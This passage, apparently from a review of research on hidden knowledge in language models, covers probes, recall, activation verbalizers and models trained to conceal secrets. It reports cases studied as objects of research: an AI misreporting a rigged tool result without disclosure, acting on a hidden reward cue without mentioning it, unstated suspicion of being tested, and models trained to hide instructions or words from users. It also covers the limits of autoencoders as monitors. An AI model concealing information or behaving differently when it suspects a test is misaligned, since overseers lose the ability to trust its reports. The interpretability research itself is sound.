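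The probe's success is narrower than 8/8 suggests, because $K$ measures only the order of the scores. The probe puts "Volvo" above "BMW Group" by only 0.015. Its highest score is 0.465, so as a classifier with the usual cutoff of 0.5, it would have rejected all six answers.

The probe had a higher average $K$ than every external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its average $K$ was 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score overall, 57 per cent higher for Gemma and 14 per cent higher for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. Even without reading the activations, researchers can therefore often get a model to confirm an answer that it would be unlikely to write.

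In the most extreme cases, 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked first an answer that sampling never produced. These cases make up about one in six of the questions on which sampling failed completely. The share of all questions falls to 7.2 per cent if the model must also give the reference answer a probability below 0.01. In 1,000 samples, the model never produced "Volvo Buses", though it did produce "Volvo".

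A preference for answers the model is likely to write cannot explain these cases, because it would put an answer the model never writes near the bottom of the ranking, not at the top. The probe could have learned such a preference from its training data, where the right answers were the models' own greedy answers and the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common. It is harder to rule out that the probe learned which names are often right, because the researchers removed repeated questions from the training data but, for record labels and manufacturers, apparently not repeated answers.

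In all these cases the researchers supplied the answer and the probe only recognised it. When they used the probe to choose among answers the model had produced itself, accuracy rose from 21.2 per cent for greedy answers to 23.7 per cent. Choosing the answer with the highest $P(a|q)$ gave 22.3 per cent, and they did not report a result for P(True). Always choosing a correct answer when the model had produced one would have given 44.3 per cent. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0 per cent, but this requires already knowing the answer.

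### A trained probe against untrained scores

The probe learned from 2,000 questions with graded answers, while the external scores involved no training, so part of the 40 per cent may come from the labels rather than from access to the activations. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) found in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* that probes trained on the correct options consistently beat the models' own choices, but their comparison has the same imbalance.

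*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by testing a probe against the model's output scores as well as its stated answers. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was given 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid, and replied "YES" every time. A linear probe separated the valid from the invalid with an AUROC of 0.964. The model's output score for "YES" minus its score for "NO" had an AUROC of 0.887 with no training, so much of the information missing from the stated answers was already available in the output scores.

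For example, suppose that two valid conclusions get differences of 5 and 4 and two invalid ones get 3 and 2. The ranking is perfect, but every number is positive, so the model outputs "YES" for all four. Moving the cutoff from 0 to 3.5 would correct the two wrong answers. Villuri and colleagues fitted one such cutoff on some of the logical structures, and it raised accuracy on others from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The probe outperformed the plain difference by 0.076 for this model and by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters.

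A misplaced cutoff cannot explain the results on factual questions, because adding a constant to every score leaves $K$ unchanged. The logic results are relevant to them only through the size of the remaining advantage, which was small and shrank as models grew. But the logic tasks were synthetic, and checking a deduction from premises in the prompt may have little in common with recalling a fact such as a record label.

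They also found that the ranking sometimes reversed when they asked for arbitrary letters instead of words like "YES" and "NO". In one case, a 4-billion-parameter model scored an AUROC of 0.03. The model evidently had the information but attached it to the wrong letter. Gekhman and colleagues also had their models reply with a letter, "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. P(True) clearly did not reverse in their study, since it was the best external score, but a different wording might have improved it.

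That possibility matters because of the maximum in the definition. One good internal score is enough on the left-hand side, but on the right the internal score has to beat every external score there could be, and the study tried three. It left out P(True) with worked examples, for instance, and a weighted combination of the three scores fitted to the same 2,000 labelled questions. If any of these matched the probe, the knowledge would not be hidden by the paper's own definition. (A better internal score might equally widen the gap.)

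Taken literally, the definition may be almost impossible to meet. A model like GPT-2 has far more token scores than numbers in its final activation, so someone with the probabilities of every token could in general work backwards to the activation, apart from its overall scale. Any linear probe on the last layer could then be rewritten as an external score, and only information the last layer had lost would count as hidden. It is more useful to ask how simple an external score can be and still match the probe, and nobody has published the answer for factual questions.

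It is also unclear how much of what such probes read is private to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from a question alone, whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's activations or a different model's. On complete test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage, partly because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the model's own activations did about 5 per cent better for factual questions but no better for mathematics.

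This does not apply directly to $K$, which compares answers to the same question, so a probe can't raise it just by detecting that the question is easy. But another model that had learned about Volvo's buses might also rank the six answers correctly, and Gekhman and colleagues did not check this. They also did not intervene on the probe's direction, so it is unknown whether the model uses the information the probe detects when it answers.

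### Encoding and recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap using only what models write, so they could include closed models that were at the frontier in early 2026. They distinguished facts a model has not encoded from facts it has encoded but cannot recall.

To test encoding, the researchers took a Wikipedia passage that states a fact and cut it off just before the answer. In one task the model completed the sentence, and in the other it answered a question placed after the passage. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the model's responses were right on either task. A fact counted as known if more than half of the responses were right on each of four questions asked without the passage. Two questions asked for the item that comes second in the source ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and two asked for the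 item that comes first ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. The frontier models had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of them but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without thinking (writing out intermediate text before the answer). With thinking, they still failed on 11 to 12 per cent. Smaller models more often had not encoded a fact. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion.

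Some of the gap arises because the two tests are not equally hard. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing any one task, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two tasks 99 per cent of the time and all four only 66 per cent of the time. Real results are not independent, so the effect must be smaller, but a single failed question in the reverse direction still makes a fact "unknown".

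The pattern of errors is better evidence for recall failure. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited, but without thinking it recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded popular facts and 63.3 per cent of the encoded rare ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts on direct questions and 74 per cent on reverse ones. When the researchers offered four options instead, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. The models could identify the right answer when it was listed, as the probe did with "Volvo Buses".

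Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals may be ordinary knowledge that the model can state in the right context. Their method cannot fully establish this, because their test for encoding requires the model to write the answer. They would therefore classify a fact as not encoded if it were present in the activations but the model could not state it in any context. In the frontier models, however, such facts could make up at most 2 to 5 per cent of the facts, and some of those are probably absent from the model altogether.

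### Thinking, training and cueing

Thinking is the most practical way to recover these facts, since it needs neither labels nor access to the model's internals. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with at most 20 per cent of facts that were not encoded. The difference suggests that thinking mostly retrieves stored facts and does not just give the model more chances to guess.

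In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examine why thinking should help with a question that involves no reasoning. They used models whose thinking can be switched off, and half of their questions were of the same four kinds as in the 2025 study. With thinking on, the models reached right answers that they had missed with it off, even with 100 samples per question.

Part of the effect doesn't depend on what the model writes. When the researchers replaced the thoughts of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on those questions rose to 55.4 per cent, from 45.7 per cent without thinking. A single "Let me think." helped less. Every extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, and this extra computation seems to help it find the answer. The filler contains no hint, so the information must come from the model. A probe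 applied when the question ends may therefore miss a fact that is stored in the model's weights but not yet readable in its activations.

The rest of the effect comes from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, the model named the wrong man. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then switched thinking off again and gave the model the list with the tenth king removed. It still answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Recalling related facts can fail because the model may invent them. On the same four kinds of question, 71.1 per cent of answers were right when all the recalled facts were true, and 32.2 per cent when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to both false recalled facts and wrong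 answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

Training can also get models to state facts they had failed to state. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct short answers given without any thinking, and removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent. After training, the models' greedy answers were right for between 6 and 13 per cent of the test questions that had produced no right answer in 128 samples before. With 256 samples, the original models could usually produce the facts that training had brought out, so the training mainly made rare answers common. It did not help on SimpleQA, where the models had answered only about 4 to 5 per cent of questions correctly before training.

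The smallest intervention is to give the model the first token of the right answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried this on 16 open models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. Among answers of two or more tokens, it corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random token lowered accuracy, and a generic opening, of the kind that worked on secret-keeping models, made no difference in a test on Llama-3.1. They compare the effect, only as an analogy, to a person recalling a word on the tip of the tongue after hearing its first sound.

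The first token could itself give the answer away. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing anything about the Games. To test this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and presented each question both with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's answer. They chose pairs in which the model assigned the two tokens about equal probability, and used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's leading candidates.

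The models abandoned their original answer about equally often after the correct token and the wrong one, so a change of answer is not evidence of knowledge. But they continued more confidently after the correct token on 60 to 67 per cent of questions, where chance would give 50. This suggests that the models held some information beyond the hint, but not much on these questions, and a good part of the improvement from cueing is probably informed guessing. Reasoning also tended to correct the same errors as the cue, which supports this conclusion. For Llama-3.1 8B, at least one of 16 attempts with reasoning solved 77 per cent of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59 per cent of all errors.

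The models also have trouble finding the right cue themselves. Searching over 36 possible first characters helped Llama-3.1 8B little. The model was more confident when continuing from the correct character than from most others, but it was usually even more confident when continuing from its own wrong one.

### How much is unsayable

Most of the hidden knowledge measured so far looks like failed recall. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models stated a fact in one context and missed it in another several times as often as they never stated it. The facts they never stated include all those they hadn't learned. No study has yet identified a fact that a model has but cannot state under any prompt.

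The best candidates for knowledge a model cannot state are still the 9 per cent of questions from the 2025 study. The models in that study were smaller, and smaller models have more gaps in what they express, so the limit of 2 to 5 per cent does not apply to them. But 1,000 samples from a single prompt test only one way of asking. Yang and colleagues elicited facts that had also been absent from 128 samples, and on the same kinds of question, the thinking models in *Thinking to Recall* produced answers that repeated sampling had missed. This evidence is indirect because it comes from different models, but it makes it likely that the models in the 2025 study could also state the answers to much of the 9 per cent.

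Gekhman and colleagues already have the list of questions for which their probe ranked first an answer that the model never gave. Researchers could ask the same models those questions again with the Wikipedia passage, with room to reason, and in reverse. If the models still failed to state a fact, and a probe on another model's activations could not rank it first, that fact would be a much stronger candidate for knowledge that only interpretability can recover.

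## Translating activations into sentences

Gekhman and colleagues' probe could rank "Volvo Buses" first because the researchers had put that answer on the list. An activation verbalizer, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences, needs no list, so it might name something nobody thought to look for. But because it writes fluently and has its own knowledge, it is harder to tell where its output comes from than with a linear probe.

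### Asking an activation questions

The older kind of verbalizer answers questions. Researchers take an activation from the model under study (the target), insert it into the verbalizer where a word would normally go, and ask about it in English. LatentQA, a method by Pan and colleagues, trains a verbalizer on cases where the answer is known. For example, a user tells the target to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The verbalizer receives activations from that conversation and learns to answer that the assistant engages the user with such paradoxes. Activation oracles get the same training plus more general tasks, such as reproducing the text around the point where an activation was taken.

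Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles of this kind in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found them unreliable. Simple rewordings of a question shifted their scores by up to 10 per cent. When the researchers asked why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, one oracle gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can also use the question itself to guess the answer. As with labelled truth probes, researchers can only train oracles on cases where they already know what the activation should contain.

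### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in the same paper, uses neither questions nor labelled answers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of features, and an NLA rewrites it as English text. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives a single activation $h$ and writes a description $z$, made up of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor, a copy of the target cut off after the layer that $h$ came from, reads $z$ and tries to produce $h$ again. Training minimises the average squared error:

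$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\right]$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer never sees the text that the target was reading, and the reconstructor never sees the activation.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar h\|^2\right]}$$

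Suppose there are only four activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and each is at a squared distance of 1 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.6, 0.3) for (1, 0), the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. If the squared error were 0.25 for all four activations, the FVE would be 0.75.

Unmodified copies of the target write nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so training began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features a language model would need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these notes from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the notes. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer more the better the reconstructor could rebuild the activation from its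 descriptions, while the reconstructor kept learning from the latest descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm start kept the writing readable. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "reward" and "penalty", and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Every score would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would get the model's motives backwards. The paper also cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA on implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard NLA, but made only about a tenth as many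 plausible claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. The test doesn't show whether the descriptions are correct.

### The tool that returned 492

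In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model worked out 491 before calling the tool and returned to that number when it replied. They also referred to deception and error, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

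To check the first part of this account, they computed an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both the tool's result and its own earlier result, but more strongly on its own. The graph supports the claim that the model computed 491 early and used it. The interpretation of the deception references depends on the descriptions alone. The model may have been able to explain the conflict with the tool if someone had asked.

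Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In another experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line in the model's instructions said even numbers would be rewarded. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one activation, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

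Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited state influences the choice but argue that the added vector may simply act like a new instruction in the prompt, so the result does not show that the original state was a belief about rewards.

### Suspecting a test without saying so

A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used the NLA to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not express. They took 50 random tokens from each of its responses, generated a description at each one, and had another model check the descriptions for references to being tested. They classified a transcript as aware if at least one description contained such a reference.

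In ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 transcripts met this standard, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4 per cent as an approximate noise level. Measured awareness exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed awareness.

Nobody can look up whether a model believes that it is being tested, so the researchers used three manipulations in place of ground truth:

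- They compared evaluations with real use, and generally found more awareness in the evaluations.
- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. Measured awareness rose and fell accordingly.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences could be noise.

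These results show that the NLA detects something related to testing, but the rates themselves mean little. If the checking model wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, it would classify about 5 per cent of transcripts as aware. The coding sessions partly control for this, but they may produce fewer false alarms than an exam question does. In the one evaluation where the model often expressed suspicion, a scenario that gives it an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA found less awareness than the model had stated outright. Sampling only fifty tokens from a long response may partly explain this, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion did not mention it.

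Šekrst and Geld object that the manipulations do not isolate a belief. A state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark format would respond to all three the same way. One description counted as showing awareness read "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions), but the model may only have recognised the style.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model a follow-up question might also have worked. They prefer the NLA because a question prompts the model to reconsider the whole conversation, and because the model might lie. Their experiment is therefore evidence about what the model did not say, but it doesn't establish whether the model could have said it.

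### Answering without the activation

A verbalizer can give the right answer without learning anything about the target model. For example, an activation from the words "United States" carries information about those words, and the verbalizer already knows that the country's currency is the dollar. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much of verbalizers' earlier success this explains.

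The researchers tested six kinds of fact, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. A verbalizer, a Llama model trained on LatentQA, answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly from activations. An ordinary Llama given the text instead also answered 64 per cent correctly. With Ministral, the scores were 61 per cent from activations and 68 per cent from text. The researchers then trained a separate model to rebuild the text from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer from the rebuilt text. It scored 82 per cent on currencies, against the verbalizer's 79, but 76 per cent on sports, against the verbalizer's 84. The activations evidently preserve the text well enough for a verbalizer to do much of the task by recovering the text and answering from it.

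To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games. A verbalizer that had not seen the biographies got nothing right. They then trained the verbalizer on invented biographies as well. Averaged over the six attributes, the LatentQA verbalizer scored 24 per cent when the target knew the people and 27 per cent when it did not. A verbalizer that reported only what the target knew should have scored zero when the target did not know them. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the target's knowledge made no visible difference. A linear probe on the informed target's activations also did poorly, at 18 to 38 per cent, so the activations may have held little for any method to read.

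These experiments tested question-answering verbalizers and an untrained method called Patchscopes, not NLAs. Experiments on models with planted secrets offer a partial answer for NLAs. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took verbalizers trained on ordinary models and applied them unchanged to copies that hint at a secret word but never say it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) recovered the word for most such models by describing how their activations differed from the original model's.

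Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions named the word far more often at the start of the model's reply, before it had given any hint, than anywhere else. This is good evidence that an NLA can report information from the target itself, rather than only guess the word from hints. Their main experiment tests whether it can do so for knowledge that nobody planted.

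### Age, period and native language

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that training would lead a model to infer but rarely to state, such as an author's age. Teenagers and forty-year-olds write differently, so inferring the author's age should help a model predict the next word, but training as an assistant probably gives it little practice in stating that age.

The researchers used three collections of documents:

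| Documents | Number | What the model had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 901 | Author's age: 10–19, 20–29, or 30 and over |
| Book excerpts | 996 | Period: 1700–1780, 1780–1860 or 1860–1920 |
| Essays in English | 849 | Writer's native language, out of nine |

The researchers removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. An NLA then described the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at a few random positions in each document, eight times per position. An ordinary copy of Qwen3-8B judged the age, period or native language, either from the document or from the descriptions alone. The researchers worded the question in 32 ways, and under almost all of them Qwen was more accurate from the descriptions than from the document.

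This is the text-only comparison that the LatentQA verbalizer did not win. The same model answered both times, so its general knowledge can't explain the difference. The labels come from records about the authors and books, so they don't depend on anyone's reading of the documents.

Descriptions of a document's activations can be more useful than the document because they can make its information easier to use. Denamganaï proves for NLAs in general that such descriptions cannot contain more information than the text about anything the text determines. So some of the work of judging the author must have happened before the descriptions reached the model that answered, either in Qwen as it processed the document or in the verbalizer as it wrote the descriptions.

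If the verbalizer inferred the author's background itself, the result is much weaker evidence about what Qwen knows. During its warm start, the verbalizer learned to imitate notes by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that had read each text and picked out the two or three features most useful for predicting what came next. Those notes could easily mention that an essay reads like the work of a Japanese student. After that training, the verbalizer might recover the gist of a document from an activation and then infer the author's background from the gist.

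A fair control would be a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the same notes but given the text as input. If it judged authors as well as the verbalizer does, the advantage would come from that training. Bazzani and Mossing do not report this comparison, but they have some indirect evidence against that explanation. Accuracy on all three tasks rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, which used no notes and rewarded only better reconstruction. Accuracy on historical period later declined while reconstruction kept improving, so the objective seems to favour this kind of information only up to a point.

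The descriptions also gave Qwen more help than the document alone would, because it could read 32 comments on its own activations for each book excerpt. Models often answer better after writing out relevant information, as the experiments on thinking showed, so a fairer comparison would let Qwen write its own notes on the document before answering.

The researchers also gave the documents to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. It did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, though it was weaker on age than on period or native language. A sufficiently capable reader could therefore infer the information from the text and put it into words, so it was not privileged under the strict definition, which excludes anything a reader could get from the input.

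"Cannot verbalize" therefore has a limited meaning here. Qwen3-8B did answer from the text, but less accurately than it could with descriptions of its own activations. Bazzani and Mossing write of knowledge that a model "can't or won't state when asked". Using 32 wordings makes it unlikely that a badly phrased question caused the lower accuracy, but there are other ways to elicit an answer. In Villuri and colleagues' logic experiments, four worked examples corrected many of a small model's stated answers. Examples, room to reason or a little training might also improve stated judgements of age and native language.

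To find out an author's age, researchers could give the text to Opus instead of using a verbalizer, but they have no stronger model to turn to when the one under study is already the most capable available. Bazzani and Mossing expect their tasks to work only for models of roughly Qwen3-8B's ability. For stronger models, they suggest finding other attributes that would help prediction but that the model cannot reliably report. Documents with known authors would suit this well, because researchers can grade the answers even if no person or model could work them out from the text.

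It is also unknown whether Qwen uses the information the descriptions reveal. Bazzani and Mossing chose age, period and native language because these attributes should help prediction, but they did not test whether altering them in the activations changes Qwen's predictions.

### Invented details

NLAs make many false statements. After a passage about Korean historical records, one description falsely claimed that the text cited the chronicle *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. They therefore recommend reading descriptions for themes and checking any important conclusion by another method.

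The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant with more training. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the problem with a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they trained this way from the start, the descriptions became vague, which is an easy way to avoid errors. The judging model could compare claims with the text and its likely continuations, but it ignored claims about the target's inner state, where people most need a verbalizer, because it could not check them.

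### Naming a state without explaining it

A description may be accurate about the text and still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description in which a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to find the right activation. The explanation about bad news would then add nothing to the score, and a false explanation might score just as well.

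Denamganaï's experiments support this concern. Denamganaï ran Qwen2.5-7B on 96 logged conversations between people and ChatGPT to obtain its activations. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, then changed one or two claims to make false versions. Another model read the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and tried to pick out the true account. Because the false versions were sometimes recognizable from their text alone, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from the wrong conversation and used the result as a baseline.

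The correct description scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, closing only 12 per cent of the distance to a perfect score. The figure was about 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, and 92 to 100 per cent for a judge that read the conversation. The descriptions did much better at identifying which of several conversations an activation came from, with a score of 0.857. A linear probe on the activation also closed at most 17 per cent of the distance, so the verbalizer may not be the only reason details are missing.

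A further experiment tested for information missing from the conversation, namely whether a hint had changed the model's answer. Suppose Qwen answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to D when the prompt says that a professor favours D. In a control case, the professor favours B, which Qwen would have answered anyway. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the hinted answer, so only a run without the hint reveals whether it mattered. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but judges gained no more than 8 per cent from reading the NLA's descriptions.

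In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood found a similar gap when models answered opinion questions under social pressure. The words in a description predicted the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on survey questions, but were barely better than chance, at 0.58 to 0.60, at predicting whether the pressure had changed that answer. On one dataset, a probe using a single dimension of the activation predicted this change with an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.577 for the description. Adding a true sentence about the influence to a description helped the reconstructor no more than adding its opposite, so training did not reward the verbalizer for mentioning the influence.

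The omission matters when someone wants to predict behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30.

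The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcripts and asked whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Letting it consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions, and the same was true for two other predictor models. The tools' output sometimes contained a useful clue, but it was misleading or omitted the relevant information about as much as it helped. For edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

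Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do under other conditions. That could explain many of Karvonen and colleagues' cases. But probes did find such information in the experiments on hints and social pressure, so at least in those experiments, the verbalizers left out something that was available to them.

Arithmetic done without written steps is also hard for verbalizers to describe. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer 4,913 competition problems immediately, then used the NLA to describe the activation just before each answer. A description passed if it mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. The pass rate rose early in training and then declined. A pass is weak evidence that the verbalizer identified the technique the model used, because it could have recovered the problem from the activation and inferred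 a suitable technique from that.

A plausible guess is less likely to pass when the test asks for a specific answer. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which an oracle had to state the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. The oracle made up numbers regardless of the problem. But the NLA found 491 in the rigged-tool case, and the Jacobian lens found the intermediate results 21 and 42 in a calculation that ended in 49. Both methods recovered results of calculations, but neither showed how the model carried them out.

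## Models trained to conceal a known secret

When a verbalizer describes a model as suspecting a test, the description is hard to check. With a model trained to keep a secret, researchers can score every guess because they chose the secret. They can also keep the secret out of the prompt and repeat the reading on the original model, which never had it. The quirky models used to test truth probes relied on the same principle, but they were not concealing anything.

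In an early attempt, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Each copy had a different word, which appeared nowhere in the training data, so the copy had to infer it from example hints. Given ten responses from each copy, the top word the logit lens decoded from the activations was correct at least once for 35 per cent of the copies. Another language model identified the word for 95 per cent by reading the hints, without access to the activations.

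### Three secrets

The larger study that followed in October 2025 kept the word game and added two secrets that are harder to guess from the model's behaviour. The first secret was an instruction, such as to reply in Polish or in three sentences. Cywiński and colleagues wrote it in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and added it to ordinary questions. Llama 3.3 70B learned to follow the instruction and never reveal it. The second secret was the user's gender. The Gemma model described earlier assumes that the user is a woman, and another version assumes a man. When the user asks how much iron they need each day, the first version's answer is 18 mg and the second's is 8 mg.

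The researchers tested whether each model used its secret by giving it a task that depended on the secret. They asked the word model to hint at any word, gave the instruction model encoded instructions that it had not seen in training, and asked the gender model 400 two-option questions, including one about the user's sex chromosomes. The trained models did about as well as the original models with the secret in the prompt, and much better than the original models without it. The secret therefore affects the trained models' behavior, but these results do not prove that the models rely on the particular representation that a lens or an autoencoder detects.

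### What the auditor could guess

A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret. It received a description of the kind of secret to look for, one exchange with the secret-keeping model, and the output of one elicitation method. For the encoded instruction, the researchers chose an auditor that could not decode Base64. It made five guesses, and GPT-4 scored the closest one for similarity to the real instruction.

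The exchange was either an ordinary request, such as asking for a hint, or a direct demand for the secret. The table gives the auditor's success rate in per cent, except for the instruction, where it gives a similarity score out of 100. For gender, guessing would score 50. "Token similarity" is a simpler method related to the logit lens. It compares an activation directly with the model's stored vector for each token. For sparse autoencoders, the table shows the better of two versions, which gave the auditor either feature descriptions or related tokens.

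| Request | Extra evidence | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 42 | 24 | 52 |
| Ordinary | Logit lens | 84 | 19 | 68 |
| Ordinary | Token similarity | 85 | 49 | 56 |
| Ordinary | Sparse autoencoder | 85 | 35 | 85 |
| Direct | None | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Direct | Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Direct | Token similarity | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Direct | Sparse autoencoder | 3 | 42 | 87 |
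| Direct | Best black-box method | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The white-box methods nearly always beat the transcript alone, and a control shows that the useful evidence came from the secret-keeping model. When the auditor received the same kinds of evidence from the original Gemma, its success at guessing the secret word fell from 42 per cent to 30 per cent or less, because irrelevant tokens misled it. The secret instruction was a partial exception, since the original Llama can already decode some Base64.

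On direct demands, black-box prompting did better than any white-box method for all three secrets, and by a wide margin for the instruction. But the researchers tuned the prompts on examples where they knew the answer, which complicates the comparison. For the gender model, ten wordings of one black-box method scored from 45 to 88 per cent during tuning. Someone looking for an unknown secret could not choose the best wording this way. The researchers also tuned the white-box methods, choosing layers for the Gemma models by trial and error.

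White-box methods also looked better in an earlier draft of the study. In that draft, the word and gender models had trained on little besides their secrets, which biased their activations towards those secrets and made the word unrealistically easy to read. For the later version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

### Refusing without recalling

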